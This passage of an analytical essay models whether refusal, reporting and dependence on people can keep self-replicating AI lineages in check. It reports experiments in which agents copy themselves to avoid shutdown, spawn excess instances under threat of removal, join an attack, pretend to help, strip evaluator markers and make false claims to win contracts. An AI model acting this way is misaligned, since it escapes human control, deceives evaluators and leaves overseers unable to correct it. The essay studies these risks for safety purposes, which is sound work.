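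His alternative is of limited use to rogue agents because property rights and contracts usually need someone to enforce them. An agent running on a stolen server cannot go to court if another agent steals from it.

### Improving skills while keeping goals

A lineage might avoid this dilemma by changing its agents' skills but not their goals. Similarly, the human immune system adapts to new infections as antibody-producing cells mutate and compete within the body, but none of their mutations enter the germ line. A lineage of theorem provers could likewise keep any better ways its agents find to get into servers and discard everything else they learn.

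Keeping goals fixed across a lineage would require goals and skills to be separable. According to Hanson, Shulman seems to assume that a mind's values could fit in a small file that never changes. Hanson replied that values in a large mind may be hard to separate from its other parts, and that parts which adapt to local conditions may also develop local values. In current AI agents, a sentence in an instruction file, such as "protect our machines", comes close to that small, unchanging file. But an agent's weights determine how it interprets the sentence, so retraining them to improve a skill could change what the agent does in response.

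Improvements recorded as text would be safer than changes to the weights. For example, a lineage could record a new method of finding hardware in a text file, which its agents could read and check before adding it to the master. Changes to the weights might bring larger gains but would be much harder to check. Combining what a thousand agents had learned would also be easier with text than with a thousand separately retrained sets of weights.

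The lineage would therefore need a reliable test for changed goals. Suppose 1% of proposed improvements alter the agents' goals, and the test catches 99% of those. About one approved improvement in 10,000 would then change the goals. If a million agents each made one approved improvement per generation and passed it to their copies, the lineage would produce about a hundred variants per generation, the highest rate in the table above. If the lineage instead approved one improvement a day for a single master copy, it would have an even chance of keeping its goals for 19 years.

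The test would also have to remain reliable as the agents became more capable. An agent with changed goals would have a reason to behave normally until it passed the test, so testing behavior alone would not be enough. The agents might keep an old, unaltered version to judge each new one, but that version would eventually have to judge agents much more capable than itself.

Shulman foresaw that competition could undermine such caution. If small gains in productivity let a lineage expand enormously, and falling behind could ruin it, lineages would be under great pressure to adopt alterations that might change their values. In the example above, a lineage that skipped the test and adopted one improvement a day would have a 50% chance that its goals had changed after 69 days. But while its rivals used time and hardware for testing, it could use its own to make copies.

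## Whether refusal to replicate can stop selection from starting

Bottlenecks, policing and master copies act on agents that already copy themselves. A simpler approach would be to prevent lineages from forming. Developers could try to train AI agents never to copy themselves without permission. If every agent refused, selection would have no lineages to favor.

Several researchers have proposed a "red line" of this kind. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) quotes two versions. Yoshua Bengio and others wrote that no AI system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", which limits what systems are capable of. Stuart Russell would also forbid failed attempts, since even those show unacceptable intent, and he thinks simple attempts would be relatively easy to detect.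 The exception for human approval matters because some ordinary jobs involve copying. For example, an agent that runs a busy online service may need to start more instances of itself when demand rises.

### One exception is enough

Agents that refuse to replicate leave no copies, so their number has no effect on the traits of any rogue population. If 999,999 agents refuse and one does not, the whole rogue population will descend from that one.

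Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-million chance per day of making an exception. A million agents running for ten days add up to ten million agent-days, with ten exceptions expected. The chance of none at all is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ e^(−10) ≈ 0.005%

For an even chance of no exceptions, the daily rate per agent would have to be about one in 14 million. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, testers would need to observe about 43 million agent-days without an exception.

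AI companies already operate on this scale. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cybersecurity incidents involving Claude. It then discovered a fourth among transcripts the scan had missed, and widened its search to roughly 481 million. These incidents occurred during security tests and did not involve self-copying, but an event with a one-in-a-million chance per transcript would occur about 480 times in 481 million transcripts.

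The calculation assumes that exceptions occur independently, but agents with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes, so a situation that leads one agent to copy itself might lead thousands to do so. This clustering makes a long run without exceptions more likely, but the first exceptions might also come in large numbers.

### From an exception to a lineage

An agent that makes an exception and copies itself starts a lineage only if its copies inherit the cause of the exception, such as altered weights or an instruction to spread. In the Palisade chain from Canada to India, each agent passed on the original prompt. But language models generate text partly at random, so an agent might copy itself because of one unusual output. Its copies would have the same weights and refuse as reliably as before, so the lineage would almost certainly end there. The one-in-a-million rate should therefore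 count only exceptions with a heritable cause, which may be much rarer than exceptions in general unless people supply the cause on purpose.

The new line must also survive. In a simple *branching process*, each agent independently leaves a random number of successful copies, with an average of R₀. If R₀ is below one, the line always dies out. If R₀ is above one and the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, Haldane's equation, with R₀ in place of 1 + s, gives the line's chance of survival. At an R₀ of 1.5, a single founder's line has about a 42% chance of dying out.

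Scarce hardware and removal by defenders both lower R₀. Suppose an agent tries to start ten copies on average, three in ten find a suitable machine, and half of those run long enough to copy themselves. R₀ is then 10 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5. If defenders removed three quarters of the installed copies before they could copy themselves, instead of half, R₀ would fall to 0.75 and every lineage would die out. Refusal instead reduces the number of founders. The table shows how the two effects together change the chance that at least one lasting lineage begins over ten million agent-days.

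| Heritable exceptions per agent-day | R₀ = 0.75 | R₀ = 1.1 | R₀ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0% | 83% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0% | 16% | 44% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0% | 2% | 6% |

Making exceptions to refusal a hundred times rarer makes a lasting lineage much less likely over a fixed period, but running a hundred times as many agents cancels the gain. Keeping R₀, the average number of new copies each copy makes, below one prevents a lasting lineage however many founders there are. R₀ may not stay below one, though, because models are getting better at breaking into servers.

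A line that is dying out can also produce a variant that survives. With an R₀ of 0.95, a founder has 19 descendants on average before its line ends. If one copy in a thousand were a variant with an R₀ of 1.5, about 1% of such founders would still start a lasting line.

### Refusing to help and reporting

An agent that only declines to copy itself does nothing to stop other agents from copying themselves. Developers could train agents to also refuse to rent servers for unauthorized copies or repair their installations, and to report those copies to people. This would lower the R₀ of any agent that still copied itself.

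Suppose a new copy deals with 20 well-behaved agents before it is ready to copy itself, and each has an independent 5% chance of recognizing and reporting it in time for removal. The copy escapes all 20 about 36% of the time, which reduces an R₀ of 1.5 to 0.54. But if the 20 agents run the same model, they may all miss the same signs. In the extreme case, where either all of them recognize the copy or none do, it escapes 95% of the time and R₀ stays above 1.4.

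Reporting resembles the policing in insect colonies, which selection can preserve because it helps the colony. Reporting agents have no descendants, however, so the habit lasts only as long as people keep running agents that have it. The advantage is that replicators cannot outbreed agents whose numbers people control. Replicators that the reporters overlook would still become more common, as with any imperfect method of removal. People would also have to sort through false alarms. At one false alarm per 10,000 agent-days, the earlier example would produce 1,000 false reports for every ten real exceptions.

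Current agents do not seem dependable at policing other agents. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the Hugging Face attack quickly joined in. They recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but took part because they hoped to get useful information and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

### Whether models copy themselves unasked

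Most experiments on self-copying measure ability. Pan and colleagues built agents around 32 downloadable models, gave each one access to a second machine and told it to replicate itself there. Eleven succeeded in at least one of ten trials, and the best succeeded in seven. These rates do not show how often the agents would copy themselves without being told to.

The same paper also reports self-copying without explicit instructions, but only in one scenario with one model, Qwen2.5-72B. The agent read a file saying that an upgrade would permanently shut it down. The researchers had told it to "maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade, and it copied itself to another server. Pan and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between the agent's goal and human intentions, but an agent that took its instructions literally might do the same. One successful run is also not enough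 to estimate how often this would happen.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested 21 models without telling them to copy themselves. Each agent managed a service on a cluster of machines. One task was to keep the service responsive under heavy load, and the other was to keep it available while an outside process removed instances. The researchers recorded how often an agent started more instances than the task required.

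| Model | Excess instances under heavy load | Excess instances under threat of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100% of trials | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 0% |

Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both started new instances in every trial of the first task, but only Qwen started too many. Under threat of removal, Claude did worse than Qwen. A developer who tested only one of these situations would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

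Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the models tend toward uncontrolled replication under pressure, which is a strong conclusion to draw from this evidence. Starting instances was the normal way to do both tasks, so a model that started more than it needed was not necessarily trying to replicate. Each model had only ten trials per task, and the weights of the Claude and GPT models never left their developers' servers.

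Explicitly forbidding agents to use the cluster's resources affected the models differently. The share of trials in which o4-mini started new instances fell from 90% to 20%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped entirely. Claude Sonnet 4 continued in every trial according to the reported figures, although the researchers write in the accompanying discussion that the Claude models complied fully. When the researchers added a threat of shutdown, o4-mini's rate rose to 30%, a difference of one trial.

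Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, studied reproduction in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic model of agents competing for food. Their agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid, used energy whether they moved or stayed put, and died if it ran out. An agent with 150 units of energy could use them to produce another agent. The researchers gave the agents no goals, but where food was plentiful the population grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most agents reproduced almost as soon as they had enough energy, while others stored more first.

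Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the agents have "intrinsic reproductive drives", but "reproduce" was one of the few actions the agents were offered. This part of the study used only GPT-4o-mini, because unlimited population growth made other models too expensive to run. A model trained on descriptions of such simulations might choose to reproduce because agents in them usually do. Context did affect behavior elsewhere in the study. When two agents faced starvation, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials under the standard prompt and in 17% when the prompt described a game. Masumori and Ikegami did not test whether agents would reproduce less if the action had a neutral name or if people had forbidden it.

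The Palisade experiment provides more direct evidence on refusal. Air and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused in only 4 of 40 and Qwen3.6-35B in none of 31. The refusals may have been a response to breaking into a server rather than to the copying. Even Qwen3.5-122B, which refused most often, went ahead in more than a third of its runs, so exceptions were far more common than one in a million.

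### Rules of conduct under selection

Even a dependable disposition might weaken in an environment that does not reward it. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. All copies in a lineage face the same situation, and only those that make the rewarded choice leave successors. If the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the rest, the lineage that grows fastest over the long run is one in which 80% of copies choose the task and 20% choose the rule. A lineage whose copies always chose the task would die out the first time the rule was rewarded, after five generations on average.

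Whether selection preserves refusal depends on who makes the copies. A developer can reward refusal by running more of the agents that refuse. In a rogue population, an agent that refuses to copy itself never leaves a successor. Brennan and colleagues describe a similar environment, which they call a sandbox. It rewards only completed tasks, and the fastest-growing lineage in it always ignores the rule.

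They also calculate how long a learned rule lasts after an agent moves from human supervision to a sandbox. Suppose an agent remembers everything and has seen people reward following the rule 1,000 times and never reward breaking it. It needs about 1,000 contrary experiences before it breaks the rule as often as it follows it, but after 37 it is more likely than not to have broken the rule at least once. If 100 copies act at the same time, it takes four contrary experiences before at least one copy is more likely than not to have broken it. This is a serious weakness in a rule against self-copying, because one violation can be enough to start a lineage.

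Forgetting weakens the rule further. If each new experience moves the agent's behavior a tenth of the way toward whatever the environment just rewarded, seven experiences that reward the opposite behavior move it about halfway there, however long its earlier training lasted. These figures describe idealized learners. Only one of the five small neural networks that Brennan and colleagues trained came close to the tradeoffs that people rewarded.

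A hard prohibition, which removes an action from the agent's options, never weakens in the model, but the agent cannot learn that the rule was wrong. If people wanted the forbidden action 5% of the time, a lineage that never took it would last for 20 such situations on average. A ban on all copying would cause this problem for agents that manage online services. A ban on unauthorized copying would avoid it, but agents would then have to judge what people had authorized, and their errors could bring back the rare exceptions.

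### Retraining and open weights

Training does not guarantee that a neural network will always refuse to copy itself, and retraining can change whatever tendency to refuse it has. For example, Hao and Ho's brief retraining made models more likely to approve extra copies of themselves, though nothing in the retraining favored or opposed copying. People who adapt a model for an unrelated purpose might weaken its refusal without noticing.

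A developer can correct a model that runs on its own servers as soon as it learns of a case where the model didn't refuse to copy itself, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded. Suppose people publish 5,000 modified versions of an open-weight model, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of having lost its refusal to self-copy. The chance that at least one has lost it is over 99%, and exact copies of that version will lack the refusal too. Someone who wanted agents to spread could also look for such a version and tell it to copy itself.

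Refusal is easiest to maintain in models whose weights stay with their developers, but those models cannot copy themselves unless they obtain the weights. They can still install other models, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. Refusing to do so would remove one possible source of founders for a self-copying line. If such a model did not refuse, the line would continue only if the installed model did not refuse to make further copies.

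Refusal could still slow a lineage after it had started, even if agents refused only some of the time. In the Palisade experiment, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 7% of its runs if refusals are counted as failures. At that rate, an agent would need about 14 attempts in its lifetime to leave one successor on average, compared with about five if it never refused. But agents would refuse some inherited instructions less often than others, and the lineages carrying those instructions would outgrow the rest, so refusal would become rarer.

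## Whether dependence on human help can favor other goals

An agent that refuses to copy itself leaves no successors, but one that helps people can still copy itself, and those people might help it in return. Samuel Butler suggested in an 1863 letter that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on people to exist. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, gives the most developed account of when natural selection would favor such kindness.

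### Help as insurance against shared disasters

In their model, the AI instances in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of them. In each cycle, an instance either puts everything into copying itself or gives up some resources to do something useful for people. After a failure, people restore some instances, preferably those that helped. The result depends on five quantities:

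- p is the chance that a shock hits in a given cycle.
- c is the cost of helping, measured as the share of its copies that a helpful instance gives up in a normal cycle.
- s is targeting accuracy, the chance that people restore a helpful instance after a shock. They restore an unhelpful one with a chance of 1 − s.
- r = 2s − 1 is the difference between those two chances.
- h is the lineage's own capacity to restore its instances, divided by the human capacity.

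Here s is not a selection coefficient, and r is neither relatedness nor a growth rate.

The inherited trait is the share of a lineage's instances that help in any given cycle. Selection favors the share with the highest mean log growth. If people offer restoration and no other reward, Lo and Zhao prove that this share is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)h/r

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The first term is the value of help as insurance, which rises when shocks are common and help takes few resources. The second term subtracts the value of restoration that people give by mistake to instances that never helped. The third subtracts the value of the lineage's ability to recover by itself.

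With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Targeting accuracy (s) | Own restoration (h) | Insurance | Mistaken restoration | Self-restoration | Favored share of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 20% | −12% | 0 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 20% | −12% | −6% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 20% | −12% | −12% | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 20% | −21% | 0 | 0 |

When s is 0.9, help disappears once h exceeds about 0.06. Even with perfect targeting, it disappears once h reaches about 0.20.

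The second row illustrates why a few helpers are worth having, assuming each restored instance leaves one copy. A lineage without helpers keeps 10% of its numbers after a shock. If 8% of its instances help, it keeps about 16%, and its growth factor in normal cycles is only 0.8% lower. If every instance helped, the lineage would keep 90% after a shock, but it would make 10% fewer copies in each of the roughly 49 normal cycles between shocks.

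People can also reward helpful instances in normal cycles, for example with money or hardware. Let B be the reward as a share of an instance's normal output of copies. Selection favors help from every instance if rB is at least c, a condition that resembles Hamilton's rule. With s = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the reward must be at least 12.5%.

Selection does not favor helpfulness when every lineage benefits equally from it. Suppose helpful agents make people richer, and people use the money to restore twice as many instances of every kind. A lineage that never helped would gain just as many extra copies without giving up anything to help, so it would still outgrow the helpful lineage. In the model, if people restore both kinds of instance equally often, selection favors giving no help at all, however much the AI population depends on people.

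### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage can spend resources on its own backups instead of on people. In the example with s = 0.9, giving up 1% of normal growth to help people saves an extra 8% of the lineage in a shock. If spending the same 1% on backups would save more than 8%, selection favors making backups and not helping people. Lo and Zhao find that the switch is abrupt, because the growth-optimal lineage uses only the kind of protection that saves more for the same loss of growth. For software, that could easily be backups, since storing weights takes few resources.

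Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without better technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances after each shock, a larger population means less human help per instance. A lineage with h = 0.01 would reach the threshold of 0.06 when the population was about six times as large. If AI agents could keep growing without human help, their helpfulness would disappear permanently.

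People may also stop targeting their help, because checking which agents have been helpful takes effort, and those who don't check may benefit just as much from the agents' good behavior. In the example, if 71% of people targeted perfectly and the rest restored agents at random, selection would fall just short of favoring any help. Below that level, people who check spend the effort and get nothing for it, so their numbers keep falling. Lo and Zhao show that targeting can sustain itself if people who check receive enough of the benefit privately and are already common.

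In their model, checking is a heritable human trait, so it would decline over human generations. Real free riding could happen much faster, because a company could cut its budget for auditing AI agents this year and rely on its competitors' audits.

### Penalties, pretense and what happens afterward

As long as humans control which systems reproduce, as in a breeder scenario, they can penalize agents that don't help. Lo and Zhao compare four types of agent when evaluators misjudge one agent in ten. Genuinely helping reduces the number of copies an agent makes by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, and copying itself outside human control reduces it by 20%. The table gives each type's growth as a share of its growth without the penalty or these reductions.

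| Penalty for agents judged unhelpful | Openly selfish | Genuinely helpful | Pretends to help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of copies | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% of copies | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% of copies | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Genuine help wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Evaluators sometimes penalize helpful agents by mistake, and a harsher penalty makes those mistakes more harmful to them. Pretenders have a fixed disadvantage and, in the model, always pass evaluation. If evaluation were more accurate, with only one agent in 20 misjudged, genuine help would beat pretense in this example at any penalty above about 11%.

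Real systems have already scored well without doing what their evaluators wanted. Lo and Zhao recount in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that one descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by removing the markers that evaluators used to detect fabricated tool use.

Even genuine helpfulness may fade once control ends. If people then restored agents indiscriminately and helping reduced an agent's copies by 5%, the ratio of fully helpful agents to selfish ones would fall to about 8% of its starting value within 50 normal cycles. If people kept targeting which agents they restored, the decline would be slower and some help might persist, but the earlier control would not affect where the population ended up, as long as the favored type was still present.

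The change could take a long time to appear. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao simulate three populations that spent 40 cycles under penalties and rewards. In the first 50 cycles after control ended, agents still chose the helpful action at least 87% of the time on average. Selection would eventually reduce this to 48%, 20% and 38% in the three populations. The median time to come within five percentage points of those levels was between 600 and 2,200 cycles.

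The appendix also gives a minimum for the average time a favored type needs to catch up with a more common one. In the earlier example, a lineage in which 8% of instances help has a mean log growth only about 0.002 per cycle higher than a lineage with no helpers. If the lineage with helpers started with 1% as many members as the other, catching up would take at least 2,300 cycles on average. A cycle in the model is a round of training and deployment lasting three months to a year, so this would take more than five centuries.

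### Whether people would get enough help

Selection might favor some help but too little for people to survive. In the model, helpful actions raise human population growth and selfish ones lower it, and both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant. If the two effects are equally strong per action and grow without limit, at least half of all actions must be helpful for people to survive. In the example with p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, restoration alone can support at most 20% of actions being helpful.

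To see how often selection would favor enough help, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative. When people offered only restoration and agents could not restore themselves, selection favored enough help in 2.4% of the combinations. Adding a reward worth 20% of an agent's normal output raised this to 36%. If agents could restore even a tenth as much as people could, selection favored no help at all in 95% of the original combinations. Nobody has measured the parameters, so none of these percentages is a probability that people will survive.

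Complete dependence gives people some protection even when agents help too little. If agents cannot restore themselves, and people become less able to restore them as the human population shrinks, each shock hits the AI population harder. The AI population then falls before it can eliminate people. When agents can partly restore themselves, the outcome can depend on chance. In 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions but different shocks, people secured lasting growth within ten human generations 52% of the time. Early shocks helped people by slowing AI growth while the human population was still expanding.

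### Copies that act together or change their behavior

The insurance argument assumes that instances choose independently, so some help in every cycle, but instances with the same weights might all make the same choice. In another appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case where a whole lineage either helps or does not help in each cycle. Selection then favors either always helping or never helping, except in an exact tie. With p = 0.02, c = 0.1, s = 0.9 and h = 0, it favors never helping. Targeting would have to be about 99.4% accurate to reverse this. Even with perfect targeting, help would disappear if the lineage could restore just 0.6% as much as people could.

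Real agents may fall between these extremes. Brennan and colleagues report that the Hugging Face attack arose from an OpenAI evaluation of roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents coordinated through their message board, so their choices were not independent, but they did not all act the same way. Communication could also make the insurance more reliable if a lineage used it to assign a fixed share of its copies to help.

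In the model, each lineage also has a fixed tendency to help, and selection alone cannot produce a better tendency that no lineage has. Agents that also learn, as in Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, can approach the best behavior even if none of them starts with it. Such agents might start helping within a few dozen cycles after people begin rewarding it, rather than thousands, but they could stop just as quickly. An agent that understood the arrangement might help only when someone was watching, or only until it had backups elsewhere.

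An agent whose sole final goal was to have more copies could work out that helping people 8% of the time served that goal. The model describes only what agents do, not their goals. Dependence on people could therefore favor helpful behavior without removing goals that favor replication. An agent that valued helping people for its own sake could also survive, as long as it helped about as often as selection favored.

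### What rogue agents would still need from people

Most people who discovered a rogue agent would try to remove it, and they would often cause the shocks that hit its lineage. They would have little reason to restore the survivors, so human restoration would be close to zero and h would be very large. Under those conditions, the model favors no help.

Some people would restore rogue agents without knowing it. A hosting company might restart its servers after a power failure, or an administrator might recover a machine from a backup that contained an agent. This would help an agent's lineage survive, but would restore selfish agents as readily as helpful ones.

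Some people might deliberately restore an AI system because they liked it, which is why users campaigned for GPT-4o's return. That would favor whatever traits made people attached to the system, and those traits might not be good for them.

Fast copying would weaken the insurance further. If a lineage copied itself daily and suffered one shared shock a year, p would be about 0.0027. With c = 0.1, even perfect targeting could not support a helpful share above 2.7%. Daily cycles would also speed up selection. The 600 to 2,200 cycles in the simulations would take about 20 months to six years.

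Paying customers are a more promising source of pressure because they can reward an agent in every cycle. Suppose honest service reduces an agent's growth by 10%. If customers reward honest agents 90% of the time and dishonest ones 10% of the time, a reward of 12.5% is enough for selection to favor honesty throughout the lineage. If those figures are 60% and 40%, the reward must be 50%.

Customers may be poor at telling the difference. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. The client, also a language model, saw the agents' claims but not their true abilities. In single-round bidding with no instructions about deception, the six models made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions. Agents could then review a session and revise their strategy. In the version that allowed deception, the win rate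 of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max rose from 12% to 56%, and its bids contained more false claims. The agents changed their strategies without producing copies, so the experiment did not involve natural selection, but it does show that a market can reward false claims when customers cannot check them.

The setup in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) could test the same question under selection. Its agents earn currency by answering questions, and new agents replace those that go bankrupt. Researchers could have customers pay extra for answers they judge honest, make some of those judgments wrong, and increase the error rate until honest agents begin to die out.

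Even customers who judged perfectly would reward only what was useful to them, and a criminal customer might reward agents for breaking into servers.
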